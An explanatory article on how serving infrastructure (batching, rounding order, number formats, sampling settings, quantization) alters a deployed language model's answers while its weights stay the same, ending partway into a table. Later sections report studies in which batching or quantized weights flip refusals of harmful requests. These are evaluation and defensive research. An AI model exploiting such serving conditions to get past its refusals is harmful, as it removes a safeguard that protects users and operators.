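# Serving infrastructure bugs and decoding changes that alter deployed language model outputs

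## How stored weights become a served answer

A large language model is a program that continues text by doing arithmetic on a fixed set of numbers, called weights. A developer obtains the weights by training the model on a large amount of text, then saves them in a file. When someone asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude a question, computers in a data center combine the weights with the question and produce an answer piece by piece. The serving stack is everything between the file and the user's screen: the chips, the compiled code that runs on them, the software that divides the chips among users, the rules for picking words, the operator's standing instructions, and the app that displays the answer.

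A deployed model can change its behavior while its weights stay the same. This happened in August and September 2025, when software bugs degraded some answers from Anthropic's Claude models, according to the company's *Model output quality* (2025). To trace such a change to its cause, an engineer has to know which layers a request passes through and how each can affect the answer.

### From the user's screen to the model

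A request starts in client software, such as a web page, phone app or coding tool. The client combines the user's words with anything else it adds (earlier messages, files, settings) and sends it all to the provider. Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, a walkthrough of a widely used open-source serving engine, follows a very small request. It contains the model's name, the words "The capital of France is", a cap of 50 on the answer's length, and a temperature setting of 0.7, which affects how the engine picks words.

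The service operator usually places a system prompt before the user's message. The prompt contains instructions about tone, permitted topics or available tools. Users seldom see it, and the operator can rewrite it at any time.

The model receives all this as one unbroken run of text, so the software uses a chat template, which inserts role markers to show where the instructions stop and the user's words begin. The format differs between models. Among the five open models compared in *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), Qwen's template opens and closes each message with special symbols, while DeepSeek-7B-Chat's uses the plain words "User" and "Assistant". A chat model learns its format in training, and its answers can change when the format is missing. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight small open models about their own nature, with and without the template. With the template,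 53% of answers contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI", and 1% spoke of feelings or other experiences. Without it, the shares were 36% and 15%. The experiment used only ten such prompts, each repeated ten times per model, but the shift was in the same direction in all eight models.

Next the server splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in the model's vocabulary. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined models with vocabularies ranging from about 32,000 to 152,000 entries.

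A busy service keeps many copies of the same model running. A router, which *Vesta* (2026) calls the front-end scheduler, sends each arriving request to one of them. In vLLM, as Gordic describes it, the router scores each copy by its queue, counting a waiting request four times as heavily as a running one, and picks the copy with the lowest score. This choice can affect the user's answer because the copies may not compute in exactly the same way. Du and colleagues point out that one copy can run in a different number format from another because of a library default, a configuration flag or an operator's decision.

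### Batches, kernels and number formats

To compute a single token, the chip has to read all of the model's weights from memory. Reading them for one user at a time would waste most of the chip's capacity, so the server processes requests from different users together in a batch. Older systems finished a whole batch before admitting new requests. Current systems use continuous batching, in which the scheduler may re-form the batch after every step, as *Asymptotic Optimality of cμ-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint* (2026) describes. The other requests in the batch can therefore change many times while the model is answering one request.

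Each request in the batch goes through two phases: prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, and decode, in which it produces the answer one token at a time. Each decode step depends on all earlier tokens, so the server keeps their intermediate results in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them ("KV" stands for "key" and "value", two sets of numbers that the model derives from each token). The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, the number of layers in the model and the width of each layer, according to the formula in *LLMRunner* (2026), a tool for testing the speed of serving systems. A single request of 128,000 tokens takes up about 32 gigabytes on the open model Qwen3-32B, according to *SMetric* (2026). Servers also reuse the cache when a new request opens with the same text as an earlier one, which vLLM checks in blocks of 16 tokens. Storing and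 reusing these results saves time and should not change the answer, but the model reads the cache at every decode step, so a wrong or coarsely rounded entry can affect every later token.

Small compiled programs called kernels do the arithmetic. Each kernel performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a particular kind of chip. A provider that uses several kinds of chip needs separate code for each. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

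Kernels work at limited numerical precision because a computer stores each value in a fixed number of bits. The fp32 format uses 32 bits, 23 of which hold the number's digits. The fp16 and bf16 formats use 16 bits, which halves the memory. Of those 16 bits, fp16 keeps 10 for the digits, while bf16 keeps 7 and uses the other three to extend its range, so it can hold much larger and much smaller numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the lost precision with the number 1.00012, which fp32 stores as 1.00012004 and both shorter formats store as exactly 1.

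Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. In one example, Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16, where the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when it then adds 0.0027. A model performs a huge number of these additions for every token. Kernels split long sums into parts to run them in parallel, and many kernels choose the split based on the batch size.

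### Choosing the next token

At the end of each pass through the weights, the model has a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, give it in its usual form, with a temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the logits before the exponential is taken, and a higher one narrows them.

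| Temperature | "Sure" (logit 2) | "Sorry" (logit 1) | "Well" (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The sampler picks one token from these probabilities, a step called decoding. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a stick cut into pieces, each as long as one token's probability. Greedy decoding skips the random draw and picks the most probable token. Engineers also call this temperature zero. The temperature formula would divide by zero at that setting, so the software picks the token with the highest logit instead.

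Operators often remove the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. With k = 2 and a temperature of 1, "Well" is removed, "Sure" rises to 73.1% and "Sorry" rises to 26.9%. Top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature because dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change their order. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set can change with temperature. With p = 0.85, it contains only "Sure" at a temperature of 0.5, "Sure" and "Sorry" at 1, and all three tokens at 2.

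Temperature affects which tokens top-p keeps, so the order of the two operations matters, and engines differ on it. By default, llama.cpp truncates first, as La Rosa notes in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026). At a temperature of 2 and p = 0.85, truncating first removes "Well", whereas applying the temperature first gives it an 18.6% chance of being picked. The order of top-k and top-p can also matter. According to *FlashSampling* (2026), vLLM applies top-k first and then top-p to whatever remains. With k = 2, p = 0.7 and a temperature of 1, "Sure" has 73.1% after the top-k step, which already exceeds p, so top-p removes "Sorry". Top-p alone would have kept both, since "Sure" starts at 66.5%. In practice, the order may have only a modest effect at common settings. When La Rosa reversed the order of temperature and truncation on seven open models,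 accuracy on two benchmarks changed by at most 4 percentage points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.

### Why one changed token matters

The server appends the chosen token to the text and feeds the whole text back into the model to get the next one. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches its length limit. Changing one token therefore changes the input to every later step. In the toy example, an answer is likely to continue as a refusal if it begins with "Sorry" but not if it begins with "Sure".

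Small numerical differences can change the output of greedy decoding. Yuan and colleagues recorded two greedy runs on the same question, both in bf16, that produced identical text up to one position and then diverged. At that position, the model in one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" stood at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the first run continued with "know" and the second with "have", which led by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

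In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after such a split. They ran 350 requests through the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again under load, with six new requests arriving per second and the server grouping them into batches. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, but after the first mismatch, most answers had almost no further run of matching tokens. This measure compares the texts position by position, so one extra word misaligns everything after it, and a low score does not prove that the meaning has changed.

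Other results confirm that a change in text does not necessarily mean a change in quality. Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with greedy decoding on a set of programming problems in both bf16 and fp16. Only 26.2% of the answers were identical token for token, but the pass or fail result on the tests was the same in 97.6% of cases. On arithmetic word problems, however, 19% of the model's final answers switched between right and wrong.

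The effect carries over to the next turn of a conversation. *SMetric* explains that a served model keeps no memory between requests. The client or the provider's software therefore has to send the whole history with each new message. Coding agents such as Claude Code do this over many rounds during a single task. An odd word in the first reply then becomes part of the input for the second. Software that shortens the history, or drops part of an earlier answer, is a separate layer that can also change the output, because it gives the model a different text to continue.

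### Faults, settings and ordinary variation

The layers can alter an answer in three ways, which call for different responses. The first is an unintended fault, a mistake in the software or its configuration. Many faults crash the program, but in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), more than 35% of the bugs had other symptoms, such as incoherent or repetitive text. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in vLLM that cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a commonsense test by nearly 30% without any error message. The answers looked plausible, and developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the cause, a mistake in the code that limits how much of the preceding text some parts of the model can use.

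Gu and colleagues also sorted 70 resolved silent faults from vLLM and a similar engine, SGLang, by where they arose. The engine's general logic accounted for 30.6%, the setup of the particular model (including its chat template) for 25.5%, kernels for 24.5%, and numerical precision for 19.4%. No single layer accounted for most of the faults. The sample includes only problems that somebody noticed, reported and solved in open-source software, so it doesn't measure how often such faults occur in the closed systems of large providers.

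Operators deliberately choose some of the settings that change a model's answers, including temperature, system prompts, limits on answer length and number format. La Rosa found in July 2026 that the default temperature is 0.6 in the file accompanying Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 in llama.cpp, and 1.0 in the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces. A developer who moves an application between systems without specifying the temperature may therefore change it without knowing. Such changes can make answers worse, and users may not know about them, but the software is working as its operator configured it.

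A model's outputs vary even when nobody has made a mistake or changed a setting. Some of this variation comes from the random draw involved at any temperature above zero. The rest comes from normal operation, when a request runs on a different machine or in a larger batch and the sums round differently.

These kinds of change can overlap. Gu and colleagues' precision category covers problems caused purely by rounding, in code without logical errors, yet users had reported them as bugs. An operator who moves from fp32 to bf16 makes a deliberate choice that also increases ordinary variation. A single bad answer looks the same to the user whichever kind of change produced it, but an engineer would repair a fault, reconsider or disclose a setting, and measure ordinary variation over repeated runs.

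## Why identical requests get different answers

Shared servers often return different answers when the same model receives the same prompt twice, even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. Horace He explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The order in which kernels add rounded numbers can change with batch size, which depends on other users' traffic. The resulting differences are tiny, but occasionally one decides a near tie between two tokens.

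### From a rounded sum to a different word

The post uses numbers of very different sizes to show that the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) gives 0.1, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. A 64-bit number holds only about 16 significant digits, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 leaves 1e20 unchanged, and the subtraction then gives 0. In the second version, the two large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1. Less extreme numbers give smaller errors, but many different ones. The post takes eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, adds them in 10,000 random orders, and gets 102 different totals, all within 10^-16 of zero.

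Kernels vary the order of addition to run faster. A graphics chip contains many processing units, and a kernel runs fastest when all of them are busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel adding up a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a chip with two units. If the row is alone in the batch, the kernel gives a + b to one unit and c + d to the other, then adds the two partial sums. If the batch contains four rows, there are enough rows to keep both units busy, so each unit takes whole rows and adds a + b + c + d from left to right. Both orders are mathematically correct, and each is the faster one for its batch size, but rounding can make the results differ in the last digits.

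The same thing happens in the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's computation. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a single row of numbers by a large matrix, then multiplied the same row by the same matrix as part of a batch of 2,048. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669, although only the number of other rows had changed. The test used much larger numbers than a language model does (each result is the sum of 4,096 products, some close to a million), so the size of the gap is not typical. Engineers call a kernel batch-invariant if it produces exactly the same numbers for a request whatever else is in the batch. Most fast kernels in common use lack this property.

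Users can't control the batch, because its size depends on how busy the service is at that moment. The other requests in a batch affect an answer only through their number and length, which determine how the kernel divides its work; their text has no effect. If the server received exactly the same requests again and grouped them the same way, it would produce exactly the same answers, but each user sees only their own request. Servers that run on ordinary processors or Google's TPUs also batch their work, so the effect isn't limited to graphics chips.

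Load can change the order of addition in other ways. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, point out that a server may process a long prompt in pieces of varying size, or delete part of the KV cache to free memory and recompute it later. Even one machine can therefore compute the same token for a request in several numerically different ways.

Whether a small numerical difference changes the answer depends on how close the contest between tokens is. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, explain this with a vocabulary of two tokens, for which the softmax formula reduces to

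p_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(-(z_1 - z_2)))

The probability of the first token depends only on the gap between the two logits. If rounding widens that gap by 0.1, a probability of 50% rises to 52.5%, while a probability of 99% rises only to 99.1%. The same error therefore has a much larger effect when the two tokens have similar probabilities than when the model is nearly certain. A greedy answer changes only if the error reverses the order of the top two tokens, as it did with "know" and "have" in the earlier example.

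Rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which numbers are added, and in a language model that order usually changes because a kernel divides its work differently. An older explanation blames parallel threads that finish in random order. Yuan and colleagues gave this explanation in June 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their passage, without naming the paper, as an example of an incomplete account. Thread timing can change results when a program uses an instruction called an atomic add, which lets many processing units add their results to one running total as soon as each finishes. But the computation that takes a language model from text to logits normally contains no atomic adds. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip, all the results were identical to the last bit. Engineers can control how a kernel divides its work, although they can't control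 which thread finishes first.

### How far the answers drift

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The lab got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the model gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are true. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were the same. One prompt isn't enough to tell how often this happens in general, and a prompt with a short factual answer would probably produce far fewer versions.

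Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores. They ran four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, using greedy decoding on 12 setups that combined two types of Nvidia chip, two or four chips at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated everything in three number formats. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, varied the most. Its results on two sets of mathematics problems were as follows.

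| Variation across the 12 setups | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 (30 problems) | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 | 1.04 points | 1.12 points | 0.12 points |
| Average standard deviation of answer length, AIME'24 | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |
| Share of MATH500 problems with differing texts | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
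| Average position of the first differing token, MATH500 | 65 | 395 | 1,826 |

The 9-point figure, which the paper's summary calls a variation of up to 9% in accuracy, is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst setups was larger. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9 points amounts to fewer than three problems. On the larger MATH500 set, nearly every answer differed somewhere in its wording, but accuracy varied by only about 1 point because most of these differences didn't affect whether the final answer was right.

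The variation in answer length was more serious. A typical AIME'24 answer from this model varied in length by more than a quarter of the 32,768-token limit for reasoning. A user who pays by the token, or who waits for the answer, would notice. The two models in the study that don't write long chains of thought varied by about 210 tokens at most, although their limit was only 2,048. Long answers have more places where the text can branch, and Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely next tokens in reasoning models often have almost the same probability.

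The 12 setups differed in hardware as well as batch size, so these results reflect more than the effect of other users' traffic and are closer to what happens when a router sends the same request to different machines. Averaging over many sampled answers reduced the variation. With 16 random answers to each AIME'24 problem, the model's average accuracy in bf16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six setups, which fell to 0.4 with 64 answers. With 64 answers, fp32 varied more than bf16 (0.7 points), which suggests that most of the remaining variation came from random sampling and little from rounding.

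Comparing output text reveals rounding differences only when they change a token. Fu and colleagues measured the token probabilities directly. They ran four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on three Nvidia chips and one from Huawei, and repeated each run 50 times with other questions in the batch. Among the ten most likely tokens at each position, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The probabilities that shifted most were between about 20% and 80%, as the softmax formula predicts.

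These shifts were similar in size across all four models and all four chips, and across four versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models look less stable than others because their top candidate tokens are more often nearly tied or because they write longer answers, not because their arithmetic is noisier. If so, a developer could estimate a model's sensitivity from the token probabilities of one run instead of repeating the run dozens of times.

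Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. Fu and colleagues used a single chip and changed the other questions in the batch, while Yuan and colleagues kept the batch size constant and compared different types and numbers of chips. An operator can't conclude from either study that a particular batch size is stable.

### What repeatable answers cost

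The direct fix is to make every kernel add numbers in the same order at every batch size. According to Thinking Machines Lab, only three operations in a typical model need this change, because only those three add up long lists of numbers.

The simplest operation is RMSNorm, which rescales the numbers that represent each token so that their typical size stays constant. The kernel can assign each token to a single processing unit, even when the batch is small and other units sit idle. For matrix multiplication, an engineer can compile one way of dividing the work and use it for all batch sizes. The lab's version was about 20% slower than Nvidia's own library. Gond and colleagues measured a larger loss for the same kernels on an H100 chip. One of the multiplications in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard version.

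Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, is harder to make consistent because the list of earlier tokens keeps growing. The usual kernel splits the list evenly into as many pieces as it needs to keep the chip busy. With 1,000 earlier tokens and four pieces, each piece has 250. When the load changes, the number of pieces can change, which moves the boundaries. The lab fixed the size of the pieces instead. The same 1,000 tokens then make three pieces of 256 and one of 232, and the boundaries don't move when the load changes.

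In a test with Qwen3-8B on one chip, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The lab's first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel cut that to 42. SGLang's developers adopted the lab's kernels within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 62% for the lab's faster version, although the two tests used requests of different lengths. In one LMSYS check, a prompt of 2,048 tokens produced 18 distinct outputs in 50 trials under ordinary serving and only one in SGLang's deterministic mode. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is slower.

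Making one request's answer repeatable can slow every request in its batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in SGLang at 931 tokens per second in the ordinary mode. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415 tokens per second.

Their own system, LLM-42, takes advantage of the fact that most tokens come out the same anyway. The server first generates a run of tokens with its ordinary fast kernels. Then it passes the run through the model again in a block of fixed size, which always uses the same order of addition, and compares the results. If all the tokens match, the server sends them to the user. If one doesn't, the server keeps the tokens before it, replaces it with the token from the second pass, discards the rest, and continues from there. It also overwrites the KV cache with the values from the second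 pass, because those from the first could affect later tokens even if every token in the run matched.

Checking is fast because the model can process a block of known tokens in parallel, as it does with a prompt. The main overhead is regenerating discarded text. The server had to regenerate about 7% of its output with blocks of 32 tokens and 46% with blocks of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short runs from several requests together. Requests that don't need repeatable answers skip the check. In the test where one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, the system produced 911 tokens per second, only slightly below the ordinary mode.

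Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, keeps the batch size fixed, because most standard kernels change their order of addition only when the batch size changes. This avoids both new kernels and second passes. CoRun processes each prompt alone and, during decoding, fills empty places in the batch with dummy entries. For a batch of 32 requests, one decoding step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. CoRun guarantees identical outputs only while the chips, software versions and number formats stay the same.

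Computing everything in fp32 removed most of the variation in answers across the 12 setups Yuan and colleagues tested, but it takes twice as much time and memory as bf16. They propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in bf16 and converts them to fp32 just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full fp32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers still diverged. Higher precision makes near ties between tokens less likely to flip, but it cannot guarantee identical answers because the order of addition still varies.

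By September 2026, vLLM and SGLang both had built-in deterministic modes, and Qin and colleagues tested whether these modes kept the logits bit-for-bit identical. They compared the logits for each prompt run alone and in batches, whole and in pieces, and with and without a reused cache. They also checked whether the model computed the same logits when processing a finished answer as when generating it. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. SGLang's passed with one attention kernel, but with another the logits matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating an answer and processing it afterward. On Gemma 3 4B, both engines failed some comparisons in every category. When only the batch size changed, the logits in vLLM's mode matched in 193 of 296 comparisons with one attention kernel and 242 with another.

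Comparing logits is a stricter test than comparing texts, since most small changes in the logits leave the chosen token unchanged. Operators can't assume that a setting called "batch-invariant" works for every model. Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, with computer-checked proofs that batching and cache reuse cannot alter the logits. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It was faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the ordinary modes of both engines.

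### When serving and training disagree

Rounding differences can also affect how a model learns. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model generate answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. A fast serving engine usually generates the answers, and separate training code then recomputes the probability of each token. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the two programs load the same weights but assign different probabilities to the same token. The training code therefore adjusts the weights using answers that its own version of the model would have produced more or less often. The standard update formula assumes the probabilities match, so the mismatch biases the adjustments. The average difference is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement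 Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports tokens whose two probabilities differed by as much as 1.0, the largest possible difference.

Developers can correct the bias by weighting each token by its probability in the training code divided by its probability in the serving engine. If the serving engine gave a token 50% and the training code gives it 40%, the token counts 0.8 times. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through without this correction but ran smoothly with it. Training also ran smoothly without the correction when the lab made both programs compute exactly the same numbers. Matching the numbers has a further advantage over the correction, which *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) notes removes the bias but still leaves weights that suit the training code's arithmetic. Those weights may not be the best ones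 for the engine that serves users. Some developers have built matching into their systems. According to Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4's training software uses batch-invariant kernels throughout.

### An objection to forced determinism

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against eliminating this variation. They say that a language model represents a range of possible answers with different probabilities, and that forcing it to give one fixed answer hides this range. In their view, a model judged by a single answer can look safer than it is because rare harmful answers never appear, and less capable because it explores only one line of reasoning.

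Researchers tested 17 models on four standard language tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, and on reworded versions of the same questions. They tested each model in two ways, taking either one answer from deterministic greedy decoding or the majority of ten answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7. They then divided accuracy on the reworded questions by accuracy on the originals. For Claude, this ratio was between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding and between 0.85 and 0.91 with the majority vote, and they report the same pattern for almost every other model and task.

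These results don't support the case against batch-invariant kernels, because the experiment changed the decoding rule, not the kernels. Batch-invariant kernels could also have produced the ten random answers. SGLang's deterministic mode lets a user attach a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, to each request. LMSYS describes this as working at temperatures above zero, so ten seeds can give ten different answers, and reusing those seeds gives the same ten again. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of randomness from that of voting, since the greedy condition had only one answer to count.

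Rounding noise is also a poor way to explore a model's possible outputs. If a token has a probability of 5%, sampling at a temperature of 1 picks it about once in 20 tries. Greedy decoding will practically never pick it, because rounding error would have to raise its score above that of a much likelier token. When rounding does produce different answers, their proportions depend on the traffic at the time, so a split of 992 to 8 between two birthplaces does not mean the model gave them probabilities of 99.2% and 0.8%.

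The argument is stronger as a criticism of testing methods. A safety test that takes one greedy answer per prompt can miss harmful answers that would appear under sampling, and making that one answer repeatable doesn't help. Joshi and colleagues accept deterministic modes for debugging, regression tests and reinforcement learning, but object to making them the default for deployment and evaluation. The measured slowdowns are a better reason to avoid that default than any loss of variety.

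### Whether batching changes refusals

A change from refusing a dangerous request to answering it could matter much more than a change from "Queens, New York" to "New York City", which is harmless for most users. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combines four studies of whether batching causes such changes in refusal. All four compared answers to the same prompts under different serving conditions, and they used greedy decoding, which rules out random sampling as a cause. Some prompts tested safety with harmful requests, attempts to get around a model's rules, and questions that invite social bias. The rest tested ordinary knowledge and reasoning and served as a control.

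The first study covered three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and batches of up to 32 requests. Software labeled each answer, for example as a refusal or as compliance. The label changed in 0.51% of the safety cases and 0.14% of the capability cases, which suggested that refusals were especially fragile. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed answers and found that the model's behavior had changed in only 17. The other 46 were scoring errors, caused for instance by a refusal in different words. The review lowered the estimated rate for safety cases to about 0.16%. That is close to the 0.14% for capability cases, but the comparison is rough because the capability figure comes from automated scoring.

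A larger study of 15 models did not find the original pattern either. Across 127,224 records, safety labels changed about as often as capability labels (0.94 times as often). The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. Safety training method didn't explain the differences, though with 15 models the study could have missed a moderate effect. How often batching changed a model's text at all was a better predictor, correlating at 0.91 with the rate of safety flips. This fits the finding of Fu and colleagues that models differ mainly in how often their top choices for the next token are nearly tied. The direction of the flips was mostly reassuring, since 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way.

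In the third study, Kadadekar tested whether the content of the other requests in a batch matters, for example whether a harmful request is more likely to get an answer when batched with particular kinds of prompts. He found no overall effect in 14,250 records. But the study could detect only changes of at least 4.7 percentage points, roughly 30 times the corrected rate in the first study, so it would have missed an effect as small as that rate. The server's records confirmed a shared batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 flips, 28 were toward unsafe answers. That imbalance is unlikely to be chance, but the 15-model study found the opposite direction, and 31 flips are too few to settle which is typical.

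In the last study, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 cases from the first study in which the label had changed. Each ran on an H100 chip, once with ordinary vLLM and once with its batch-invariant mode. With the ordinary kernels, 22 labels flipped, all on safety prompts, and 25 texts changed. With the batch-invariant kernels, no labels or texts changed. The prompts, models and chip were the same both times, so this is good evidence that these flips came from the order of addition.

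The test doesn't measure how common such flips are, because Kadadekar chose the 55 cases for their instability. The labels again came from automated scoring, so some of the 22 may have been changes of wording. The test also covered only one version of vLLM and the same three small models, two from the Llama family and one from Qwen. Qin and colleagues later found mismatches with Gemma 3 4B, so the same setting might not remove every flip in other models.

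The 0.16% rate depends on one person's reading of 63 answers, which no second reviewer checked. It also comes from test prompts, many of them written to probe the limits of a model's rules, rather than from ordinary traffic. None of the four studies tested the very large models behind the main commercial chatbots, or models that run across many chips at once.

Kadadekar concludes that batching is worth testing but is not the most urgent concern, since quantization had much larger effects in related tests. Kadadekar recommends running safety prompts and ordinary questions with the batch size and kernels that users will get, then comparing the answers with those from requests sent alone. If almost no text changes, flips in refusals are unlikely. If many answers change, someone should read the apparent refusal flips, since nearly three quarters of those in the first study were scoring errors.

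## Lower numerical precision and different hosts of the same model

Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, which saves memory and time but rounds them much more coarsely than the 16-bit formats described earlier. Rounding differences from batching vary with traffic, but a quantized copy of the weights has the same errors for every user, so it can shift a model's behavior consistently. Companies that serve the same open model often choose different number formats, and they also differ in prompt formatting, output limits and other settings that can matter more than precision.

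### Rounding to a coarse grid

Suppose one part of a model contains four weights, and the software rounds each to the nearest multiple of 0.25.

| Original weight | 0.30 | -0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded weight | 0.25 | -0.50 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Error | -0.05 | -0.05 | +0.10 | -0.10 |

The file can now hold the small whole numbers 1, -2, 3 and 0, plus the step size of 0.25. The model uses its weights in dot products, which multiply each weight by an input and add up the results. With inputs of 2, 1, 1 and 3, the original weights give 0.60 - 0.45 + 0.65 + 0.30 = 1.10, while the rounded ones give 0.50 - 0.50 + 0.75 + 0 = 0.75. With inputs of 1, 1, 3 and 1, the same rounding errors raise the result instead, from 1.90 to 2.00.

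A 4-bit format has 16 values, with 15 steps between them. If the numbers span a range of 1.5, each step can be 0.1 wide. If one large number stretches the range to 15, the steps grow to 1, and every number between -0.5 and 0.5 becomes 0. Quantization software limits this damage by giving each small group of numbers its own step size. Some methods, such as AWQ and GPTQ, also run sample text through the model to decide how to round.

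Operators can set the precision of weights, activations and the KV cache separately. They round the weights once, before any request arrives. Activations are the intermediate results that the model computes for each token, so their rounding errors depend on the text. The model reads more rounded KV cache entries as the text gets longer. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis lists such mixed setups in its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it uses 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations in the layers that hold most of the model, and an 8-bit cache. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it uses 4-bit weights in those layers and a 16-bit cache.

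The models' developers recommend these precisions, so a 4-bit label doesn't always mean a host has degraded the model. The developer can include the rounding in training so that the weights adapt to it. According to NVIDIA's *kimi k2 thinking* (2025), Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K2 Thinking and lost no quality.

An API user can't tell which of these formats a host uses unless the host says so. The user might notice a lower price, faster output or worse answers, but these don't reveal which numbers the host rounded. Problems are most likely to show in long answers. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* recommends a mathematics test with long outputs because short tests can miss cache bugs and damage from quantization.

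### What quantized weights do to refusals

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether quantized models that keep their text quality also keep refusing harmful requests. The tests covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, text quality improved or fell by less than 2 points while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Developers often check a quantized copy for quality and assume that its safety behavior is unchanged too, so they could miss such drops. Five of the nine combinations appear below. BERTScore measures how closely an answer's meaning matches a reference answer.

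| Model | Method | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
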